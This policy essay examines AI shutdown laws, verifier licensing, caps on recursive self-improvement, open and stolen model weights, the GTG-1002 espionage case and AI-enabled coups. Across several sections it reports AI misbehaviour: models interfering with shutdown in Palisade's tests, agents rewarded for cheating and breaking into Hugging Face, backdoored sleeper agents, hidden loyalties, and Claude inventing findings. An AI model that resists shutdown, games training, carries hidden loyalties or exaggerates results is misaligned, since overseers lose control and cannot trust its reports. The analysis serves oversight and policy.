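A state office that has to decide within hours whether a catastrophe is imminent will rarely have its own evidence. California would rely on independent verifiers that test developers' models and safety claims. Two recently signed laws already provide a basis for this. SB 813 sets up a framework for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

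The November report would add a licence that the state could revoke if a verifier lacked independence or expertise. It also suggests that officials might assign verifiers to companies. In Illinois the developer chooses its own auditor and even the state receives a redacted report, whereas California would get the findings unredacted. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

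Under a licensing system, some of that pressure would come from the state instead. A verifier that depends on officials for its licence and its assignments may hesitate to contradict a governor who has just called a model dangerous. Random assignment and fixed grounds for revoking licences would reduce this risk. But random assignment requires a good number of verifiers, and Wiblin says there are not yet enough qualified ones to audit every developer in depth.

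### Putting a cap on recursive self-improvement

California's most unusual proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with people doing less and less of the work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". CSET also notes that observers disagree about whether the way researchers now use AI is the start of Good's feedback loop or just people using ordinary tools.

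A simple formula shows why the last human tasks matter so much. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work on a new model and finishes that share almost instantly, then

speed of development = 1 ÷ (1 − a)

relative to people doing everything. At 50% the work goes twice as fast, at 90% ten times and at 95% twenty times. The formula leaves out the computing time that experiments need, which would slow all of this down. But it shows where the temptation lies, because near the end of the process removing a small amount of human work doubles the pace. Checking what the AI has done is part of that human work.

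Oversight would also fall behind. A developer that takes six months to build a new model with people doing all the work would take 18 days at ten times the speed, and could build about five models between quarterly reports. An error in one model could pass to its successors. OpenAI found that automated grading had rewarded its agents for cheating in training. If such agents help to train and grade the next model, fewer people are in a position to notice such errors.

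Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic notes that its own models produced the ratings. The company also reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May, though this does not measure how much research gets done. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

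None of these figures comes from an outside body, and each company decides what to count. An official who wanted to know whether development was speeding up dangerously would have to rely on the developer's own account. California's report would require companies to disclose every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems that do AI research. If the risk became unacceptable, the state could cap that share.

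Limiting computing power makes sense because it is easier to measure than ideas. But Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their research unless the law defines it carefully. A cap set as a share of a company's computing power also loosens as the company grows. Under a 10% cap, a company that triples its computing power can triple its automated research without breaking the rule. An absolute limit would avoid this, but officials would have to keep revising it as models became more efficient.

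A cap could also leave Californian companies behind foreign competitors that the state cannot regulate. Other proposals would give officials better information but no means of slowing AI development. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, and guidelines for managing rapid improvement. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

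The cap may not survive in California either. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to put incident reporting and "real shutdown authority into law". Wiblin, who considers the cap the most important part of the plan, points out that Becerra did not mention it when he welcomed the report.

### False alarms and essential services

An official who can act on a threat will sometimes be wrong. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that a measure would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

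p × H > C

A week without any revenue would cost Anthropic about $900 million. If the shutdown might prevent a hypothetical $50 billion of harm, it makes sense when the chance of preventing that harm is above 1.8%, leaving aside the losses of Anthropic's customers. A restriction that works equally well at a tenth of the cost makes sense above 0.18%. Officials who can restrict a model in stages can therefore act earlier and on weaker evidence, and their mistakes do less damage.

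The worst effects of a shutdown could fall on the model's customers. A hospital might use a model to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, for example, and the order could take effect at two in the morning. The federal bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and allows a switch to a backup or an earlier version. But an earlier version may have the same fault, and the company has to warn users only "to the extent practicable". Hospitals and utilities need a way to work without the model anyway, because a cyberattack or power cut could take it away without warning. Neither proposal is known to require them to practise this. A drill that tests only whether the developer can switch the model off leaves untested whether customers can work without it.

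### Officials who misuse the power

An official with the power to stop a dangerous model can also use it to threaten a company that has annoyed the government. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that this worry is realistic, though the two courts that heard it reached different results. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a Secretary who wanted a pretext would need only one instance of a model hiding an action from its monitor. Much of the evidence would also stay secret, because the bill exempts companies' non-public information from disclosure laws.

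Supporters can point to the bill's safeguards, which include the report to Congress, the appeals court and the requirement of proportionality. They can also argue that the government already has less targeted tools. The bill's sponsors say the Department of Commerce used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. A specific law with a right of appeal might restrain officials better than improvised use of such tools.

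Those safeguards would work better if orders expired. Congress could let the Secretary order a shutdown immediately but have the order expire after three days unless a judge confirms it. This would not delay the response to a real emergency, and to keep the order in force, the government would have to show its evidence to someone outside the executive. California's narrower conditions also help, but the officials who apply them would answer to a governor with political ambitions. Exchanges limit favouritism by fixing the thresholds for trading halts in advance, which is much harder to do for a threat that nobody has seen before.

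### A false sense of safety

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks a mandatory kill switch would do little good. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill immediately to deal with a cyber intrusion. He expects the bill to create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the official standard and stopping there instead of competing to be safer.

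The dates of the Hugging Face break-in support his point about speed. His point about the baseline is weaker, because Lieu says companies currently have no legal duty to keep any shutdown mechanism, and companies could still choose to exceed a minimum. The danger is greater if the required capability exists only on paper, like the account limit that Knight Capital had not connected to its order system. Regular drills would reveal such a fault, but they would not help with copies of a model on servers the developer does not control.

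### Models that resist being shut down

A shutdown order is effective only if the company's shutdown command works. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested whether models would allow a shutdown by giving them simple problems and telling them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when the instructions told them to allow it. In some versions of the test this happened almost every time.

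The results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that, in an early version of the test, the interference disappeared when the instructions clearly stated that the shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that the models were trying to finish their work under conflicting orders, and gives little support to the idea that they wanted to survive. Palisade still found interference in later tests with clearer instructions, so ambiguity does not explain all of it. Uuk and colleagues also found only weak evidence of self-preservation, and OpenAI's agents showed no sign of it at Hugging Face.

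Whether a model blocks a shutdown to finish a spreadsheet or to preserve itself makes little difference to the person carrying out the order. In either case, the company needs a way to stop the model without its cooperation, such as cutting off its servers through controls it cannot reach. This is harder at a company whose agents maintain its own software, because a model that writes most of the code may also have written parts of the shutdown system. Shutdown drills should therefore include people who can disconnect the machines without using that system.

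## Models that are released, stolen or hijacked

A shutdown order works only if the company that receives it runs every copy of the model. Control of a capable model can pass to others if the developer publishes the weights, or if someone steals them or misuses the model on the developer's servers. Nobody can recall published or stolen weights, but a developer can cut off someone who misuses a hosted model if it notices the misuse.

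### Weights that anyone can download

After a developer publishes the file containing a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can copy, change and run the model without contacting the developer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban them, or withdraw the model. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. If the European Commission ordered a recall, the provider of an open-weight model could only stop offering new downloads.

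Developers usually keep the weights of their most capable models secret, so the risk to the public depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average, on an index that combines many tests of ability. Its estimate from earlier data was three months.

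AISI measured the gap between open-weight and closed models for cyberattacks alone. It tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from February, four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could carry out long attacks by themselves on simulated company networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

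AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had only a few networks to test on. It also cannot tell from these runs whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. However, in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a larger gap, putting Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

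In April 2026, AISI saw Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 make some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. Suppose a developer restricted a capability that first appeared that month. The table shows when an open-weight model would match it under each estimate.

| Estimate | Lag | Open-weight match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | August 2026 |
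| AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI, simulated networks | 7 months | November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability | 6–7 months | October–November 2026 |
| AISI, models from 2025 | 6–10 months | October 2026–February 2027 |

The August date was probably too early for cyberattacks. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, better at them than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. Counting back six to seven months from Epoch's October post gives mid-March to mid-April, so GLM-5.3 may have come close to the April level without reaching it. AISI had warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump, and a lag measured during steady progress may not apply to a sudden leap.

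Even ten months is short compared with the time it takes to make a law. If California passes a shutdown law in 2027, it will normally take effect 21 months after April 2026. Restricting a closed model therefore mainly gives defenders time, which helps only if hospitals, banks and software companies use it to repair their systems.

### Stolen weights

A thief gets a finished model without paying to build it. RAND (2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, whereas running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or word fragments). RAND also cites reports about Meta and the French company Mistral as evidence that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

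RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. No level is guaranteed to stop those attackers, and an attacker one category up can probably get through.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Who could still steal the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Professional hackers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
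| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Leading state hacking groups in routine operations |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state groups | The most capable states, if the theft is a top priority |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Possibly the same states, on a good day |

SL3 calls for two independent layers of security and SL5 for eight. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world except when the model is in use. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not on the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an operation that a top state had made a priority.

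The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so one defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave. SL4 includes hardware that does this. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. At one megabyte per second it takes 23 days, which gives even a slow security team a good chance of noticing. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very useful and cheap, while others expected them to fail and to get in the way of legitimate work.

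The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says developers do not publicly state which security level they have reached. The speaker estimates that most frontier developers are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few may have some SL4 measures. If that is right, a capable state that made theft a priority could probably steal models from any of them, and an employee could steal models from some. California's SB 53 lets large developers choose their own level of protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has begun to turn RAND's top level into requirements for data centres.

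Securing the weights also doesn't protect what employees know. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's security levels to the methods behind a model, which can leak through a conversation or a conference talk. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs $80 million of computing power today could be built for $10 million in two years, if the price of computing power stays the same. A competitor that learns the methods early reaches that lower cost sooner, without having to steal any files.

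A developer's own government could also steal its model weights. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes armed break-in and military takeover, but RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker working in secret. It warns that a company's weights will be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

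Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, broke in, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Human operators picked the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from exploration to break-in and the choice of which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims.

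The spies kept a human in the loop at the important checkpoints, much as Singapore's framework for AI agents recommends. People were directing Claude and could have stopped it, so nobody had lost control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it. But courts in the victims' countries were unlikely to be able to hold those people accountable.

Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It could do this only because Claude ran on its servers, where it could see the requests. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer would have seen the requests or had an account to ban.

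Outside experts doubted parts of this account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised it for omitting technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would help other defenders look for the same group. Dan Tentler, another security specialist, found it hard to believe that attackers got such reliable work from a model that often refuses ordinary users' requests or frustrates them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-weight models out of existence.

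The complaint about evidence is fair. Anthropic's report does not explain why the company blames China, and only Anthropic has the logs behind the figure of 80 to 90%. The company had a motive to exaggerate, since the story makes its model look powerful, but it also had to admit that spies had used its product for real break-ins. That makes the basic event more believable than the exact percentage. More such cases followed. The Malpedia index of security research lists 37 more GTG labels under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, though the labels don't show how serious each case was.

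### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The order took effect at once. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

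The order's legal basis was export control, which restricts who may receive a technology. American law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the government's letter did not detail the concern. The company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass a safeguard. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

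The controls lasted 18 days. The government let Anthropic partly bring back Mythos 5 a few days before they ended, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to strengthen its cyber safeguards and work more closely with the government. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a "fragile truce".

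The episode shows that a government can cut off worldwide access to a hosted model in one evening, without a kill switch law. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least require an incident first and allow an appeal to a federal court. By contrast, Congress has exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for export controls, from most ordinary court review. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but wants a transparent and fair process set out in law, according to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

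Nationality was also a poor way to separate dangerous users from harmless ones. A way around a safeguard also works for an American criminal, who would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to check passports. Foreign engineers at Anthropic, who might have helped fix the problem, lost access. In the government's defence, it could use export law at once, and the models came back with stronger safeguards.

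This power does not extend to models whose weights are public. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in the same month, and no order from Washington could withdraw them. A foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 overnight had good reason to consider a model that nobody else could switch off.

### Security duties, customer checks and staged release

A law could require a minimum RAND security level for models with dangerous capabilities. This makes sense because a developer bears only part of the harm when a thief uses its model to attack others, so it will probably spend too little on protection. The requirement would slow research, since fewer people could work directly with the weights. The highest levels may also require help from the government, which would bring the developer closer to a government that might one day want to misuse its model.

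Another proposal would make cloud providers check their customers, as banks already must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers identify their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office a year later. Such checks could expose someone who rents thousands of chips to train a model or run a stolen one for many users.

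They would be much less useful against a small group with an open-weight model. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. A thousand attempts would cost about $46,000, which would hardly stand out among the bills a cloud provider sends to businesses. A state can use its own computers or hire through a front company. Every honest customer also has to hand over identity documents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, already advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

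Staged release gives trusted users access first. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Partners that maintain widely used software can look for weaknesses in it before attackers get an equally capable model. Developers of open-weight models could similarly host a model for six months and watch how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights. The drawback of staged release is that somebody has to choose the partners, and they are unlikely to choose, for example, a small hospital abroad.

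Of these measures, only limits on publishing weights deal directly with the fact that release is permanent. But GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 all come from Chinese companies, so an American or European limit would mostly restrain developers who are not in the lead. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

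### The case for openness

AISI warns about the dangers of open weights, but it also uses them in its own safety research. Anyone can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission, whereas the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could not run OpenAI's research model. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and the developer cannot change or withdraw a model they depend on. Open-weight models also put downward pressure on prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. If only a few companies hold all the capable models, those companies and the governments with authority over them gain power over everyone else.

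Openly released models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

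GTG-1002 shows that keeping weights secret does not keep spies from using a model, and supporters of openness can cite it for that reason. But Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do when users run their own copies.

For most abilities, such as translation or ordinary programming, the benefits of openness easily outweigh the loss of control over a published model. A few abilities could help someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon. When that danger is uncertain, a developer has good reason to delay publishing the model, because it cannot take the model back afterward.

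A sensible test before publication would be to remove the model's safeguards, as some users certainly will, and compare its dangerous abilities with those of open-weight models already available. If the model adds nothing to those abilities, keeping it closed protects nobody. But if the test allows small increases, they can add up. If each new model could be 5% better at attacking networks than the last one published, the newest could be about twice as capable as the first after 15 releases, even though every model had passed.

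## Companies and governments that control AI without answering for it

If a developer keeps a model's weights secret, the developer controls every copy, and so does any government with power over the developer. If the model also obeys faithfully, its safety depends on who gives the orders.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use obedient AI to seize power over a country. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

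### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators have so far depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order, delay it or leak it. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Special forces commanders refused to attack, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so a ruler would no longer need their consent.

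The number of people involved also affects whether a plot stays secret. If each of n people has a chance q of exposing it, then

chance that someone exposes the plot = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person in a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot involving 500 people has a 99% chance of being exposed. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and real plotters choose their partners carefully. AI systems could also report a plot, but copies of one model tend to behave alike, so if one doesn't report it, the others may not either. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a few held back, but none alerted a human.

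In one of the three routes to power that the paper describes, a leader makes the AI systems in the army and civil service loyal to him personally. He could introduce them for the ordinary reason that they cost less than staff, and each replacement would remove someone who could have refused an order.

Control could also pass to one person through a hidden loyalty, where someone inside a developer trains a model to behave normally but secretly serve that person. Governments and companies could then install the model, and if it helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that hidden behavior can survive standard safety training. Even after that training, their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024.

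The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, find flaws in software or design weapons, while everyone else has weaker systems or none. AI that speeds up AI research would widen this gap. If a developer is four months ahead of its rivals and starts working ten times as fast as they do, it will make 40 months of progress at their pace in the four months they need to reach its starting point.

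Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to adopt rules against using AI for coups, and to train AI systems used in government to follow the law instead of an individual. They also propose auditing systems for hidden loyalties, securing them strongly against tampering, and giving several independent bodies access to the most capable ones so that no group has sole access.

The most obvious criticism is that no AI system can yet replace an army, and robot soldiers would still need factories, fuel and repairs. A sudden military coup therefore seems distant. Planting a hidden loyalty in a model requires much less, because an insider could do it before the model is capable enough to be dangerous.

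Following the law is also difficult for an AI system in a constitutional crisis, when both sides claim to have the law on their side. A system that chooses between them is settling a legal dispute that nobody appointed it to settle. A leader who controls parliament and the courts can also change the law. Requiring AI systems to follow the law therefore protects better against a sudden seizure of power than against an elected leader who removes checks one at a time. Training models to refuse some government orders gives their developer a say in what the government does, which is what the Pentagon objected to in Anthropic's case. Sharing the most capable models among several bodies creates more places where they can be stolen.

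The risk that people use AI to stage a coup is hard to separate from the risk that AI systems seize power for themselves, which worries some people much more. Someone who takes over a country with AI must trust it with weapons and administration, and can hardly employ many independent people to check on it. Such a coup would therefore make it easier for a disloyal system to take power from the plotters.

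### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI had one of the strictest governance arrangements in the industry. A nonprofit's board controlled the company that sold ChatGPT, and the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying without giving details that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

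Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so the dismissal also put their money at risk. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

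No one could legally overrule OpenAI's directors, but they needed staff and computing power to run the company, and others controlled both. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the board also lacked the information it needed to supervise Sam Altman, the chief executive.

The episode does not show that the board was right. Its members had explained their decision to almost nobody, and the employees' revolt held them to account in a way the nonprofit's rules did not. A law firm's 2024 review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and concluded that his conduct had not required it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot verify that conclusion.

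The next check on OpenAI came from two elected officials, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Because a charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose, the attorneys general could have sued to stop the change, and they used this power to set conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned only about 26% of the company but kept the right to appoint and dismiss its directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can require protective measures, including stopping a model's release.

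These conditions are stronger than the arrangement that failed in 2023, because a mass resignation cannot make an attorney general drop a lawsuit. But the foundation is not very independent of the company it controls. At the start, everyone on the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board.

The power to stop a release also mattered little in the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that carried out most of it. The committee could have required other measures, but only if it had known something was wrong. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems.

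### Who could change Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X. Like other developers, xAI steers its chatbot partly through a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to every conversation. In 2025 the company had to explain Grok's behavior several times.

| Date | What Grok did | xAI's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee had changed the prompt without asking |
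| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | An "unauthorized modification" had bypassed the review process |
| Early July 2025 | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | Outdated code had made Grok imitate extremist posts on X for 16 hours |
| Mid-July 2025 | Searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions | Grok had reasoned that it should find out what its maker thought |

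xAI blamed an individual in each of its first two explanations, but in doing so it conceded that one employee could change what Grok told millions of people. No outside body confirmed either account. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review, and have people monitor Grok around the clock, but less than two months later Grok was praising Hitler.

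Publishing the prompts let outsiders see that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that the company removed this line after the July posts. But the published text did not show the outdated code.

Review by colleagues also does little to restrain the owner, who can dismiss the reviewers. In June 2025 Musk publicly complained that Grok was repeating "legacy media" in an answer about political violence and promised to work on it. He broke no rule, and newspaper owners have always influenced what their papers print. But an owner's influence is harder to see in a chatbot than in a published article, because each person gets a separate answer and users are rarely told who chose its slant.

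The searches for Musk's opinions are especially relevant to concerns about hidden loyalties because they may have happened without anyone planting a loyalty. According to xAI's explanation, the model inferred whose opinion should count from information about who had made it. If that is correct, an auditor who looked only for a secret instruction would have found nothing.

Despite these failures, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million two days after the company apologised for the July posts. It announced similar contracts with xAI's competitors at the same time.

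### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company replaced the commitment with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

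Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if careless ones carried on. This is a serious argument, because rivals would still release their models and the careful developer would have less influence over how the industry uses them. But the new condition makes a pause least likely in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners, and it leaves Anthropic itself to judge how close the race is.

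The withdrawal broke no law. The old policy let the board approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic and can elect most of its directors. The trustees did not have to consent to the change, though they could in theory replace directors who weakened the policy too far. Customers, regulators and the public had no vote on it.

Anthropic could make the same promise again only if its competitors made it too, and such an agreement has legal risks. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development and for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. Plaintiffs have since filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord,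 Executive Orders* (2026). Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a court may not accept the product's danger as a reason to allow it.

Selling shares to the public would bring AI companies more scrutiny and more pressure. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, but investors would probably object to a long pause. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

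### A pact of 308 words

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chief executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI signed for their companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

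The one-page accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should check it again, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and see that the problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court could enforce it as it stands. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, was written by a former negotiator at CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, an agreement that CFIUS makes with a company must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the accord, the signatories only "believe" that each company "should"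 adopt the four layers. The former negotiator writes that any government lawyer would strike those words because nobody can show that a company has broken them. The companies use "will", which is firmer, only for their plan to meet regularly and set standards.

The accord makes a stronger commitment near the end, where the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises. It has often done so over privacy policies and could try the same here. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company that hired any auditor could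 claim to have kept its word.

### The officials in charge of the accord

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and runs its working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, government personnel chief Scott Kupor and Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

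The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should deal with AI. The task force agreed to commission the president's science advisers to report on risks, and did not discuss new laws. Its leaders have warned companies not to delay reporting incidents. According to Stan, the task force's first case involves an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications.

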